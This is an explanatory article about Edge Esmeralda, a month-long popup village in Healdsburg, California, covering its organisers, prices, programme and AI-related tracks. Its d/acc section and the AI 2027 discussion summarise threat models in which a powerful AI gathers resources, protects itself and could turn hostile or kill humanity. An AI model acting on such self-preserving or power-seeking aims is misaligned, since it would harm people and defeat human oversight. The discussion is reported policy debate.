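# Edge Esmeralda: the 2025 popup village in Healdsburg and the series it belongs to

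## What is Edge Esmeralda, and who is behind it?

Edge Esmeralda is a month-long gathering held each summer in Healdsburg, a town in Sonoma County, California, about an hour and a half north of San Francisco. The organisers call it a popup village, a temporary community whose members live, work and hold events together for weeks. The first edition ran in June 2024, the second from 24 May to 21 June 2025 and the third from 30 May to 27 June 2026. Participants sleep in the town's hotels and rental homes, share workspaces during the day, eat together in the evening and run talks and workshops for one another. The subjects include artificial intelligence, cryptocurrency, longevity, town planning and education.

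Edge Esmeralda is named after the two organisations that run it. Edge City organises popup villages in several countries. The Esmeralda Land Company wants to build a permanent community, called Esmeralda, on 266 acres in Cloverdale, fifteen minutes from Healdsburg.

Edge City co-founder Timour Kosters reports in *Case Study* that about 1,300 people took part in the 2024 edition, and roughly 200 of them stayed the whole month. The youngest was six weeks old and the oldest 86. Kosters says the organisers first recruited people who had attended earlier Edge City events or followed the Esmeralda project, and that many participants came from the San Francisco Bay Area. The event's website invited "founders, scientists, urban planners, researchers, engineers, philosophers, storytellers", according to Sonoma Magazine's *A Temporary Village Is Popping Up in Healdsburg*, which put the price at up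 to $2,000 for visitors and $200 for county residents. The Bohemian's *Futuristic ‘Popup Village’ Calls Healdsburg Home for June* reported that some locals dismissed the website's language as "word salad".

### The popup village as a form

Edge Esmeralda is modeled on Zuzalu, a two-month gathering in Montenegro that Vitalik Buterin began in March 2023. Buterin founded Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared ledger that many computers maintain without a central operator), and had been reading and writing about online communities that might acquire their own territory. By 2022 he thought the discussion had stayed theoretical for too long. In *Why I Built Zuzalu*, Buterin (2023) compares the design with hacker houses and conferences, which his circle already had. Hacker houses, where programmers live and work together, can last for years but hold only ten or twenty people. Conferences hold thousands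 but end within a week, leaving little time for chance meetings to lead to anything. He chose a size and length between the two, with two hundred people staying for two months.

The preparations took under three months. A team of four, later eight, rented about a hundred apartments at a resort in the off-season, which lowered the price. About a dozen people each invited others, and an application form circulated among Ethereum developers, longevity and biotechnology researchers, European rationalists, and people who study new forms of community and government. The team supplied a healthy breakfast, a meeting room and a web page where any resident could book the room without permission. Residents organised the rest, including daily cold plunges, cooking groups, karaoke and eventually whole themed programmes.

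Buterin judged that Zuzalu worked because a two-month stay becomes a person's life rather than a break from it, as a four-day conference would be. This has become the standard argument for popup villages. He acknowledged that many residents were young, about a third were already digital nomads, and the few families with children stayed only for days. Nobody tried to govern Zuzalu by blockchain, an old ambition of his community, because it was too small or too brief to need it. Buterin came away without a clear idea of what should follow.

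Enough imitators followed for researchers to treat them as a type. *Infrastructuring Pop-Up Cities with “Social Layer”* (Ji and Hu, 2025) defines a "pop-up city" as a gathering of 100 to 200 people who live together for four to eight weeks, use the buildings of an existing town and organise most of the programme themselves. Ji and Hu helped build Social Layer, the scheduling software that Edge Esmeralda used in 2024. Participants add sessions themselves, without the committee that would select speakers at a conference. They enter a title, time and venue, and the session appears on a shared calendar. The system flags room clashes, and others can indicate that they may attend, with no formal registration.

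Kosters reports that participants organised more than 93 per cent of the 2024 sessions in this way. He considers what happens afterwards equally important, because a speaker who stays in town for days or weeks can hold a second session for people interested in the first. Shared dinners on most nights also give people a chance to continue conversations, and those who expect to meet again have less reason to rush an introduction.

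Edge Esmeralda only partly fits the definition. Its core of about 200 full-month residents was almost exactly the size of Zuzalu, but more than a thousand others came for shorter stays, which may have been more like attending a long conference than living there. Kosters concedes that people who arrived in the fourth week found the mood already set and were unsure how to join in.

Buterin now sees such dilution in popups generally. In *Let a thousand societies bloom* (2025), he writes that they have tended to become shorter, narrower and more generic, until they approach "a few more conferences and hackerspaces". He adds that short-term rentals are expensive, that a forty-day village can have little better than cardboard furniture, and that visitors with niche interests struggle to involve local people more than superficially. To involve them more deeply, he suggests returning to the same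 place for years. He has also begun to urge Zuzalu's descendants to set up permanent sites. Edge Esmeralda returns to Healdsburg every summer, and its organizers hope it will lead to a permanent site, so it is an unusually direct test of his advice.

### Edge City and the Esmeralda Land Company

Janine Leger and Timour Kosters founded Edge City in 2024. Leger had led the public-goods funding programme at Gitcoin, a platform that finances open-source software, and then helped run Zuzalu and its successor in Istanbul, ZuConnect, according to Devcon's page *Janine Leger*. Kosters had spent a decade building and investing in startups, according to *Edge City* in the directory of Network School, a community founded by the investor Balaji Srinivasan.

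The same entry lists seven villages, more than 11,000 participants and over $1 million in grants for Edge City by 2025. That is an average of nearly 1,600 participants a village, more than the 1,300 Kosters counted in Healdsburg in 2024 or the 800 The Healdsburg Tribune reported at Edge City's village in Thailand later that year. Either some of the other villages were much larger or the total counts visits rather than people.

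Edge City describes itself as a "society incubator". A startup incubator gives young companies money, advice and a place to work, and Edge City applies the idea to customs and institutions. In its Request for Experiments, a call for proposals for the 2026 village, it argues that startups test products, papers test arguments and conferences test networks, but they seldom test ways of living. A village supplies several hundred willing people for a month, long enough for side effects to show. Someone with a design for a local currency, a voting system or a health study can try it on them, change it and publish the result. Edge City wants many such villages, and by 2026 it had run nine on four continents. Buterin calls it a perfected "pipeline" and has heard that it covers its costs, though he adds that it is not cheap to attend.

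Devon Zuegel, who founded the Esmeralda Land Company, wants to create one permanent place. She is a Stanford graduate who worked as a software engineer at GitHub and Affirm and volunteered for the housing campaign California YIMBY, according to SFist (2024). Her model is Chautauqua, a lakeside settlement in New York State where she spent childhood summers and where families still gather for lectures and concerts. The Esmeralda project's website bases its method on the history of Chautauqua, which began in 1874 as a camp of tents and grew into a town as people came back year after year. Zuegel calls this a "ladder of commitment". It addresses the problem that nobody wants to move to a community that has no members yet. Edge Esmeralda is meant as the lowest rung. In their Edge Esmeralda invitation to a 2025 open house, she and Leger told county residents to think of it as a temporary college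 campus and a "prototype".

The partners can therefore share a village but want different things from it. Edge City could count a month as a success if it produced a good experiment that moved elsewhere. Zuegel needs to learn something from the month about building in northern Sonoma County, and to gather people who might one day live there. The Congress for the New Urbanism (CNU) is an association of planners who favour walkable towns. Its article *Chautauqua-like village proposed in California* describes her street plan as conventional by CNU standards and the community "software" as the more interesting part. If that is right, she is using the popup to work out the more original part of her project.

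Some critics tie Zuegel to the Network State, Srinivasan's idea that online communities should acquire land and eventually political standing. The Nerd Reich's *Esmeralda* makes this connection and describes the idea as a drive for corporate-controlled territory. The movements do share intellectual ties. Buterin had reviewed Srinivasan's book before he planned Zuzalu, and Zuegel spoke at a Network State conference in 2024. But Zuegel is asking the city of Cloverdale for permission to build, which someone trying to escape its authority would be unlikely to do. Buterin also observes that the popups have mostly stopped seeking legal autonomy since 2023.

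### What d/acc means

One theme of the 2025 programme's final week was d/acc, a proposal by Zuzalu's founder, Buterin, to speed up technologies that favour defence and spread power. He set it out in *My techno-optimism* (2023), a month after the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto for faster technological progress of every kind. Buterin shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm and thinks that delaying technology in general by even a decade would do great harm, but he makes an exception for AI.

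He regards AI as a new kind of mind that may overtake the human one, and he takes seriously the possibility that it will kill everyone. The argument is that almost any goal gives a powerful system reason to gather resources and protect itself, and that humans are an obstacle to both. Even if people survive, he expects those living among friendly superintelligences to have about as much say in events as pets. He also fears what human rulers could do with the technology. Cheap automated surveillance might let a handful of people repress a whole country, and a robot army would have no soldiers able to refuse orders.

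Many plans to avert these dangers would give a small group extreme and opaque power in the hope that it behaves well. Buterin thinks this recreates the problem. He calls his alternative d/acc, adapting the name of e/acc, or effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential.

"Defensive" describes technology that makes it easier to protect people than to attack them. Buterin's favourite example is Switzerland, which could manage with a weak central government partly because its mountains are hard to invade. "Decentralised" means that the protection works without an authority that decides for everyone what is true or safe. In *d/acc*, published in January 2025, he connects the two by arguing that small self-governing groups can survive when defence is easy, but that people look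 for a strong protector when attack is easy, and that protector may then keep power permanently. "Differential" refers to choosing which technologies to promote. He credits effective altruists with the earlier version of this idea, differential technology development, which calls for promoting protective inventions and discouraging dangerous ones.

For defence against biological threats, he wants better filters and ventilation in buildings, which slow an airborne virus whether or not anyone has identified it. His example of cyber-defence is Zupass, an app that Zuzalu residents used to prove they belonged to the village without revealing which resident they were. It relied on zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Information defence covers cases where people can't easily agree on who the attacker is, such as misleading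 posts on social media. He admires Community Notes, the system on Twitter (now X) that attaches a correction to a post when users from across the political spectrum rate the correction helpful.

Defences of this sort often protect groups, so testing them requires a group. Buterin suggests in the January essay that crypto communities, with their events and popups, are good places to test them. His example is Cursive, an app that Edge City participants in Thailand used to find shared interests while their answers stayed encrypted.

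### Can defence keep pace?

Critics have raised two objections. The first is that offensive and defensive technologies may not be separable. Buterin admitted in 2023 that some technologies are both and that their roles change over time, but he argued that unclear boundaries do not discredit a principle, just as disputes over taxation do not discredit freedom. That is a fair answer for edge cases, but biotechnology is harder to treat as one, because the 2023 essay warns that modern bioengineering makes it easier to create deadly viruses, while the 2025 essay lists gene editing among the advances that will help defend against them.

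The other difficulty is speed, which Buterin called the most compelling criticism he had received. If human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence three years after that, there may not be time to refit the world's buildings and computers, and somebody must slow the dangerous work down. In January 2025 he responded by accepting some regulation. He would begin with legal liability for those who use, supply or develop AI, and perhaps also for owners of equipment that a rogue system hijacks, which would give them a reason to secure it. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would run only while they received weekly signatures from three international bodies. The signatures would cover every machine or none, so no government could quietly exempt its army. He called both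 measures stopgaps, because what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years, and he thought the world should use the delay to build defensive technology.

Buterin returned to the question in July 2025, about three weeks after the second Edge Esmeralda closed. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) responds to a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which superhuman AI arrives by 2027 and may have wiped out humanity by 2030. Buterin doubted that the ending followed from the premises. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover the planet with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put sensors and air filters into buildings by then.

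Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, granted that careful preparation could foil any particular attack, and that slower progress would leave more room for it. He doubted that a friendly second-strongest AI would exist, because companies merge, a six-month lead may be decisive, and a developer that works to make its system trustworthy will probably fall behind those that do not. In the same discussion, Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out that AI systems would be designing the defences by then, and that hostile ones could design them badly. Tom Davidson, who studies the speed of AI progress, was more hopeful. He argued that physical construction takes years even for a superintelligence, so a rival six months behind might still be in time.

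Most of this disagreement is about whether anyone trustworthy would have an AI nearly as capable as the leading one when the leading one turned hostile. Air filters and encrypted applications would not ensure that, even if they work well. A pause in computing might help if developers used the time to learn how to make their systems trustworthy, but it would require agreement among governments, which a month-long village cannot test.

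## How did the 2025 village work, and has it become a yearly institution?

For the second Edge Esmeralda, the organisers rented rooms in three buildings around Healdsburg's central plaza, according to Edge Esmeralda's *Village Overview & Map*. The Hub had desks and meeting rooms and was open from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m. The Loft was for group work, and the Wellbeing Space was for workouts, families and social events. A seven-minute cycle path, which the organisers named Serendipity Lane, led to a second cluster of venues and lodgings. Participants arranged and paid for their own accommodation. Edge Esmeralda's guide to a typical day put shared houses at $2,000 a month and hotel rooms at $150 to $300 a night.

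### Tickets, the calendar and a typical day

Participants applied and then bought a pass for anything from a week to the full month. Longer stays cost less per day. When tickets went on sale, Edge Esmeralda said this was because much of what the organisers wanted to test was how people live and work together. Nearer the opening, it added passes for a weekday ($205), a weekend day ($260) and a whole weekend ($460). These covered the public sessions and communal spaces, but some spaces and activities were only for people with longer passes. A month's ticket cost about $2,500 at full price in early 2025. With a place in a shared house, the total would have been roughly $4,500 before food and travel.

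Edge Esmeralda's organisers said in their programme outline that they were leaning towards a "bazaar" rather than a "cathedral". Eric Raymond's essay on open-source software uses "bazaar" for a project anyone can contribute to and "cathedral" for one built by a small closed group. The organisers supplied rooms, meals and a shared calendar, and found hosts for the main tracks (themed programmes lasting from a day to a week). Participants organised the rest, from a weekly yoga class to a residency of several weeks. Hosts who wanted closed sessions for specialists had to let anyone apply and also put on something open to everybody.

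Zuegel (2024) counted 551 sessions over the thirty days of the 2024 village, or about eighteen a day, hosted by 167 people. That is roughly one participant in eight, so most people attended sessions without hosting any. Kosters noticed that people enjoyed the month more when they helped to organise something, but he saw that the calendar would become overwhelming if everyone did. For 2025 he hoped to give people other jobs, such as leading small discussions or welcoming the next week's arrivals.

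A typical weekday began at 7.30 with a run through the vineyards, yoga, or a cold plunge and sauna. Breakfast followed at 8.30, and from 9.30 to 12.30 people worked on their own projects in the shared rooms. After lunch they could keep working or join a workshop. Participants gave talks from 4.30 to 6.30, everyone could eat together until 8, and members of the village ran the evening activities. The schedule left people up to six hours for their own work and two for talks, roughly the reverse of a conference. It suited those who could work remotely, and the organisers expected many participants to use the village as their office for the month. Weekends had more sessions because short-stay visitors arrived then.

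### Themes, residencies and experiments

A build week from 17 to 24 May, new in 2025, let early arrivals set up the rooms and test the technology. Four themed weeks followed:

- **24 May to 1 June, Protocols for Flourishing:** health, longevity, biotechnology, neurotechnology and consciousness.
- **1 to 8 June, Reality Reinvented:** virtual reality, hardware, AI, d/acc and governance.
- **8 to 15 June, Environments of Tomorrow:** cities, education, farming, culture and climate.
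- **15 to 21 June, Emergent Futures:** demonstrations of what people had made during the month.

The organisers described these as guidelines and later changed them. The Healdsburg Tribune printed an earlier outline in which the last week was about decentralised technologies and included d/acc. The revised outline lists d/acc in the second week.

In its closing review, Edge Esmeralda (2025) counted fifteen tracks, which varied widely in length and openness. According to Edge Esmeralda's *Week 1*, the transhumanism workshop lasted one afternoon. Protocol Labs, a company that develops decentralised internet technology, hosted two and a half days on brain-computer interfaces. Vital Futures, the health track, offered daily labs, blood tests and evening salons. The Uniswap Foundation, which supports a cryptocurrency exchange, helped run a week of off-the-record discussion among crypto researchers.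 Other hosts ran tracks on AI, d/acc and town planning.

Residencies were the main addition to the 2024 format. A residency is a selected group that stays for a long period to work on projects within the village, and there were three:

- **Long Journey Residency:** the investment firm Long Journey Ventures supported fourteen people working on synthetic biology, neurotechnology, fertility and AI infrastructure.
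- **World Builder Residency:** developers made apps with the tools of World, a digital identity and cryptocurrency project. They produced card games and payment systems, among other things, and three projects won cash bounties.
- **Edge City Fellowship:** seven people aged 18 to 25 attended all four weeks at no cost. They ran workshops and built prototypes, including a robotic arm that plays chess.

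The first two also benefited their backers. An investment firm could watch potential founders at work for a month, and World could see how people used its products. That gives companies a reason to keep paying for residencies, but also some influence over which projects a village includes.

Children had a day camp at Dragonfly Farm with outdoor play, art, DJing and some AI-assisted programming. A ten-year-old named Billy ran what the organisers called a "Minecraft internship", recruiting adults to help build his world in the game.

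The organisers also counted thirteen experiments, their term for products, tools or social arrangements that people tried out on the village. Keoni Gandall built a biotechnology laboratory from homemade equipment, ran DNA tests in it and finally used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to make several loaves of grape-flavoured bread. Fulcra Dynamics, a personal data company, combined readings from participants' wearable devices. Edge City later said that there were hundreds of devices and that a live dashboard showed the group's sleep, movement and stress. Both projects were more demonstrations than tests, since neither had a stated question that its results could answer.

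Constellation, a neurotechnology project, came closer to research. Its volunteers wore caps that recorded their brain activity for an hour a day over four weeks, to provide data for a model of brain states. Edge City calls the recordings one of the largest such datasets from outside a laboratory and reports that Constellation has since raised $10 million. The village could supply people willing to wear a cap every day for a month in ordinary life, and few studies can find such volunteers.

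### Three editions compared

Nearly all the attendance figures come from the organisers. The 2024 column below relies on Zuegel and Kosters, and the 2025 column on the programme outline and the closing review. Edge City used the 2026 attendance figure while planning, and Edge Esmeralda (2026) published the 2026 prices a few days before the opening.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | June | 24 May to 21 June | 30 May to 27 June |
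| Attendance | about 1,300 "people" | 850+ "residents" | 800 expected |
| Staying all month | about 200 | about 250 planned | – |
| Countries | – | 66 | – |
| Tracks | 25 | 15 | – |
| Sessions | 551, 93% run by attendees | – | – |
| Experiments | – | 13 | – |
| Month ticket, full price | about $2,000 | about $2,500 | $3,000 |
| Month ticket, local price | about $200 | $1,120 to $2,240 | $2,655 |

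Attendance seems to have dropped by about a third between 2024 and 2025, but "people" and "residents" may not mean the same thing. Kosters lists the 1,300 of 2024 under "Residents", although most of them came for shorter stays. If the 2025 review also counts short-stay visitors as residents, the drop is real. If it leaves out visitors on day and weekend passes, the drop could be smaller than it looks. The number of tracks also fell, which fits a smaller event, so a decline is more likely than not, but its size is uncertain.

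It is also hard to tell from the organisers' counts whether the village attracted more children in its second year. Their closing review reported more than 80 "kids and families" in 2025, while Edge City's call for experiments the following spring reported more than 160. Zuegel had counted 80 children, without their families, in 2024.

The third edition kept the same general plan. It opened with health, covered governance and AI in its second week, and ended with Environments of Tomorrow. Edge Esmeralda's *Preview of the Environments of Tomorrow Week* (2026) listed 25 confirmed sessions for that last theme. The children's camp became a "kids residency" for ages two to twelve, which cost $710 a week or $1,830 a month. Children who did not join the residency could come to the village for free.

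Experiments became more formal. Alethios gave every participant free access to its software for running studies. Edge Esmeralda's *A Rare Look Inside Your Biology, with Enveda* describes a plan by the drug-discovery company Enveda to take repeated blood samples from 15 to 20 people over a week and measure hundreds of small molecules in them. Volunteers would eat standard meals on the first two days and record their sleep, caffeine and exercise. Those who used the sauna or cold plunge could give extra samples before and after. A group this small can show how much one person's blood chemistry changes in a week, but it cannot establish much about the effects of village life, particularly without a comparison group living at home.

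In the same announcement, the organisers describe more than 500 people sharing a rough schedule "for weeks at a time". That would be twice the number of full-month residents planned for 2025, so either long stays became much more common or the organisers used the phrase loosely.

In *edge city recap* (2026), a blogger called fazexpoint describes paying $800 for the second week and staying on when a spare ticket turned up. Someone at the front desk asked about the blogger's interests and suggested events and people to meet, the kind of welcome Kosters had found missing for late arrivals in 2024. The blogger drifted between talks for their first week there and felt "minimally productive", then learned to program with AI tools, ran a workshop, found $9,000 in funding for a project and made many friends. This is one enthusiast's experience, but it fits Buterin's argument for long stays, since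 most of the benefits came after the week the blogger had paid for.

### What locals paid, and how Healdsburg responded

In 2025 the organisers replaced the $200 ticket for Sonoma County residents with a 10 per cent discount, raising the local price to between $1,120 and $2,240. The lower price was for people who contributed work or skills, or who received a need-based scholarship. Residents who hosted a visiting scholar or builder at home received a free month.

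Zuegel told The Healdsburg Tribune that locals had asked to take part in everything, especially the meals, and that the new price reflected full access. That explains why a full ticket cost more, but not why the organisers stopped selling a cheap ticket for people who only wanted to hear the talks.

By late May 2026 a month pass for locals cost $2,655, about 11 per cent below the standard price. The price rise since 2025 is somewhat smaller than it appears, because the 2025 figures date from months before the opening and prices climb as the event approaches. Locals could also attend free on Wednesdays in 2026, which restored some of the casual access they had lost. The local discount was much smaller than the one for the next village, in Goa, where Indian citizens paid half price according to Edge City (2026).

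Healdsburg residents were doubtful at first. Besides the complaints about "word salad", some thought the organisers were out of touch for promoting the Foss Creek Pathway as a place for chance meetings. The Healdsburg Tribune noted that several violent crimes had taken place there in the preceding months. Hundreds of county residents still came in 2024, partly because of the low price. Simone Wilson, who covered the village for the Tribune, called it one of the "weirdest, wildest, most ambitious" things she had seen in the town.

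Kosters describes a good deal of practical cooperation that year. Residents led history walks and art classes, and the city managers of Healdsburg and Cloverdale gave a talk about running a town. Restaurants took turns hosting the nightly dinners, and the organisers persuaded some of them to cook without seed oils. Zuegel reports that use of the town's Bird rental bikes tripled. In 2026 some shops and restaurants gave ticket holders a discount, which suggests they valued the trade. But these reports come from the organisers and do not include takings or hotel occupancy, so the benefit to local business is plausible but unmeasured.

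Interest among residents is harder to track after the first year. The registration page for Edge Esmeralda's 2025 open house in Healdsburg lists 17 people as having gone, although others may have walked in without registering. By May 2026 the village was familiar enough for the Healdsburg Tribune to mention the coming "Edge", evidently the popup village, without explaining it. But the paper still saw it as something from outside, and the same item called the 77th annual country fair perhaps the most "thoroughly Healdsburg" event on the calendar.

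### A yearly event without a home

Edge Esmeralda has taken place three summers running, in the same town and for about four weeks each time. Vital Futures, Environments of Tomorrow and the residencies all returned in 2026, and the organisers rented the same three buildings. The Hub's entry on the 2026 *Venues* page still reads "Welcome to the Main Hub at Edge Esmeralda 2025!" Reusing arrangements that work saves a lot of effort and helps an event become a habit.

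The organisers have also begun to describe the village as a recurring event. Zuegel presented the second edition as a response to the many people who had asked to come back for longer. The 2025 ticket announcement promised a "once-in-a-lifetime experience", while the 2026 one referred to "every time we do one of these events". When Kosters reposted the 2025 closing review (Sculti, Kosters and colleagues, 2025), he wrote "Another Edge City in the books". Network School's *Edge Esmeralda* entry calls the village one of the most established recurring events to descend from Zuzalu, which is probably true, though popup villages of this kind date only from 2023.

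Chautauqua, Zuegel's model, sets a higher standard for a yearly institution. Esmeralda's *Vision & Inspiration* page describes Chautauqua's nine-week summer season, when visitors return to a town that exists all year. Edge Esmeralda's rooms go back to other uses at the end of June, and its organisers must find rooms again the next year. The planned community in Cloverdale cannot yet provide a permanent home because, in August 2026, its developer held only options on the land and was still seeking permission to build, CNU reported.

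Edge City looks more settled than any one of its villages. After Healdsburg in 2025, it began holding evening salons in San Francisco every two weeks, which it described as "inspired by the best of Edge Esmeralda". It scheduled eight days in Bhutan for September, including its half-day forum for participants and Bhutanese leaders in the capital, Thimphu. Four weeks in Patagonia were to follow in October and November, and the Goa village was due to run for three weeks in October 2026. The Bhutan event fits Buterin's complaint that popups are getting shorter, but Healdsburg has kept its full month.

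The format is easy to move to other places. Edge City's instructions for people who want to host a residency in Goa repeat its preference for a bazaar over a cathedral, and tickets there follow nearly the same rules as in California. A bad year in one town therefore need not end the series. Edge City could also leave Healdsburg without giving up much of its method, so Zuegel's project nearby is a stronger reason to stay than the method is.

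The village's finances are also uncertain. It belongs to a nonprofit that intends ticket revenue to cover its costs, which include venues, weekly dinners, insurance, scholarships and a core team that starts planning at least nine months ahead. Kosters says partnerships also contributed in 2024. Patrons can pay $7,500 or more to support cheaper tickets, and in 2026 Edge City asked companies to fund individual experiments. The ticket announcements list types of expense but no amounts, so they don't show how much the village depends on sponsors or whether it has reserves. If it has none, one year of weak sales could put the next edition in doubt.

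Ante, one of the 2025 experiments, tried to spread that risk through crowdfunding. It invited residents to pledge money for the next popup village, using a system that records pledges on a blockchain. In principle, this lets a community commit to a future event before the organisers sign any leases. The closing review does not give the amount raised, and the ordinary ticket sales of 2026 suggest that Ante has not replaced the usual way of paying.

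If a village takes nine months to plan and opens in late May, its organisers need to start by the end of August. Zuegel announced the exact dates of the 2025 edition before the end of 2024. As of early December 2026, no dates for a 2027 edition appear to be public.

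## What did the village do about AI and d/acc?

Three tracks in the 2025 village dealt directly with AI or with d/acc, Buterin's proposal to speed up technologies that protect people and spread power. They took up ten of the village's 29 days. Participants also tried AI tools in smaller experiments and residencies. In 2026 the organisers offered a personal AI agent to everyone who stayed for more than a day.

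### How the Truth-Seeking AI track ran

The Cosmos Institute, which runs seminars and funds prototypes for technologists interested in philosophy, hosted a track called Truth-Seeking AI from 26 to 29 May, led by Brendan McCord and Avantika Mehra. The group met for sixteen hours in total, from 10 a.m. to 1 p.m. each day and from 2 to 6 p.m. on the last afternoon for a hackathon. Edge Esmeralda advertised the track to philosophers and engineers, but anyone in the village could join or watch most of the sessions. The morning sessions clashed with salons on consciousness, and the hackathon clashed with a workshop on transhumanism.

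The track drew on two ideas about how people discover that they are wrong. In Socratic dialogue, one person questions another until they expose a contradiction in the other's beliefs. Karl Popper argued that a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning some possible observation would show it to be false. An AI system based on these ideas might ask users for their reasons before it answers, or list the evidence that would count against its answer. The hackathon was for building tools that support human judgment and critical reasoning, according to Edge Esmeralda (2025).

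An assistant could do everything its users ask and still leave them worse at thinking for themselves. This differs from the worry about hostile superintelligence in Buterin's essays.

The closing review, *Month in Review* (Sculti, Kosters and colleagues, 2025), mentions the researchers and founders who came but none of the prototypes. The Cosmos Institute's list of past events, *Seminars & Events*, gives only the title, place and month. The institute's grants may be connected to the track. In May 2025 it launched a $1 million programme for truth-seeking AI with the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group. By August the two had chosen 27 winners, who each received $1,000 to $10,000 and ninety days to build a prototype (Cosmos Institute, *Introducing the First Cohort of AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners*, 2025). One of them, Socratic Mirror, is an assistant that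 questions its user, which is very close to the track's subject. But the institute does not connect any winner with Healdsburg, so the grants and the track may simply share a theme.

### d/acc Week and a safety hackathon

Aleksandra Smilek and Lou de K of NODES hosted d/acc Week from 2 to 6 June. Participants had a shared workspace, philosophical salons and time for what Edge Esmeralda called "speculative builds". The sessions covered privacy, defence and distributed infrastructure. The hosts planned to launch Shift Grants for early projects in fields such as biosecurity and neurotechnology. These subjects match Buterin's priorities fairly well.

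It is harder to tell what came of them, because the closing review does not mention the Shift Grants or describe anything that participants built during the week. On 26 June the organisers announced five "Inflection Grantees" working on health, climate, biotechnology and materials, according to Edge Esmeralda's *Programming* (2025). It is unclear whether these were the Shift Grants under another name, and none of the listed fields is AI or cyber-defence.

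Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist at the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, took part in a salon during the week on machine consciousness and "existential hope", the idea that the future could go extraordinarily well.

*Defeating the Intelligence Curse Hackathon*, by Sumathi and Pan, announced a one-day hackathon that dealt with AI safety much more directly. The "intelligence curse" is an argument by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, who were both due to speak. Governments funded by oil revenue often neglect their citizens, and Drago and Laine fear that states and companies could neglect people in the same way once AI does most of the work. After a talk and a panel, participants had six hours to build demonstrations of specific threats, online defences, or tools that make people more capable. Prizes totalled $2,500.

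The event page lists 40 attendees, some of whom may have joined by video. It gives no date, but Drago and Laine published their argument in the spring of 2025, so the hackathon took place at either the second or the third edition.

### The Cybernetic Society Summit

The summit, on Sunday 15 June, had the largest recorded audience of the three tracks. Edge City's *Cybernetic Society Summit* page lists 309 attendees, though this may be the number of registrations. The investment fund Cyberfund organised the summit with Gensyn and Blockchain Builders, a fund that backs founders from the Stanford area. They asked what society will look like after powerful AI, and what people should build now so that it works for everyone.

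Gensyn is building a network on which machine-learning jobs can run on any capable device, with no central owner deciding who may take part. Because the jobs run on strangers' computers, the network includes software to check that those computers did the work correctly, as well as software for coordination. If this works at a large scale, people could develop AI without renting computing capacity from a few big companies.

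Most of the thirteen talks were about building AI or the systems around it. Jan Liphardt of OpenMind spoke about robots in cities, Xiaoliang Qi of Stanford about AI scientists, and Daljeet Virdi of OpenBlock about using cryptocurrency to coordinate AI agents. Andy Matuschak, who designs tools for thinking and learning, was one of the few who spoke about the user's mind. Speakers from Cyberfund and Gensyn had about a third of the speaking time, including a forty-minute session called "Why Decentralized AI wins". No title on the schedule suggests a talk arguing the opposite.

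A serious argument against decentralised AI comes partly from Buterin's proposal for an emergency pause in computing, which depends on controls in industrial AI chips. A network that could train powerful models on ordinary devices would make such a pause easier to evade. Decentralised AI would weaken the companies that now lead the field, but it could also remove one of the few ways to stop a dangerous project.

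### Smaller experiments with AI

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital ambassador at large, spoke with Kosters about digital democracy during the track on cities. Tang is known for promoting "plurality", the use of technology to help people cooperate across their differences. Harmonica tried something similar in the village. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Harmonica* (2024) entry describes it as a virtual facilitator that runs conversations to find out what a group thinks about a topic. In Healdsburg, people discussed human flourishing with an AI moderator, taking part at different times.

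The experiment also used tools such as Polis, in which people vote on one another's short statements. The software groups voters with similar opinions and shows which statements have support across groups. Community Notes uses a similar method. The closing review does not give the number of participants or any statement they agreed on, so readers cannot tell whether the AI moderator found more common ground than an ordinary conversation would have.

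The best-documented experiment was a very small data centre on a farm, which Ben James, who blogs as benbyfax, describes in *We built a solar data center on a farm*. Volunteers collected twenty surplus solar panels, three battery systems, two borrowed graphics processors and a satellite internet connection. They put the server and batteries in a tent made for growing plants, with fans, an air filter and silica gel to control moisture. The cooling could remove 700 watts of heat, about the output of a small electric heater, and six panels supplied enough power most of the time.

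The machine ran day and night without a grid connection. Anyone could submit a computing job or use the open models Llama and DeepSeek, which the team hosted on a single consumer graphics card. A village with its own computer depends less on cloud companies, which suits d/acc. But James mainly wanted to show that solar panels, batteries and backup gas are a quick way to power data centres, and the largest AI companies could use that method too.

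The developers in the World Builder Residency worked with World ID, which lets people prove to an app that they are human without revealing who they are. This could become an important defence as AI-run accounts multiply, but the residency did not test whether World ID keeps bots out. The residency offered $15,000 in prizes for apps that were useful, inventive and well integrated with World's products. According to Edge Esmeralda's *World Builder Residency 2025* (2025), first prize went to h011yw00d, which uses AI to turn social media posts into short films, ahead of a collectible card game and a service in which a robot handwrites letters.

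Two of the seven young fellows took nearly opposite approaches to AI governance. Jason Hausenloy, a Berkeley student, was writing about how the United States could deter other countries from developing dangerous AI, and how governments could keep protecting workers after automation. He was also a researcher at the Center for AI Safety and at the AI Futures Project, which produced the AI 2027 scenario that Buterin answered that July. Alex DeNuzzo wanted to create an AI agent with full legal rights. According to Edge Esmeralda (2025), the agent would own property, pay taxes and cease to exist if it could no longer afford its computing.

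### Gaps in the 2025 programme

Going by the schedules, decentralisation got by far the most time, with five days of d/acc Week and most of the summit. User autonomy came second, with the Cosmos Institute's four days. Tang's talk and the Harmonica experiment dealt with public deliberation.

The village had very little on technical alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI and now at the Meaning Alignment Institute, spoke for twenty minutes at the summit on "Full Stack Alignment", the idea that AI systems and the institutions around them must be jointly aligned with human values. No session was devoted to model evaluation, which tests for dangerous abilities or behaviour. The closest was a fifteen-minute talk by Charles Martin on signs that general intelligence is emerging. Regulation of the leading AI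 companies does not appear in any track description, although Hausenloy's subject was close to it.

These are gaps in the official programme, and participants may have filled some of them. Participants ran nearly all the sessions in 2024, and closing reviews seldom mention small talks from the shared calendar. The organisers also expected people with relevant knowledge. Their early list of speakers and attendees includes Tom Conerly of Anthropic and Emmett Shear, whose company Softmax works on alignment, though the advertised programme listed Shear under Consciousness Week.

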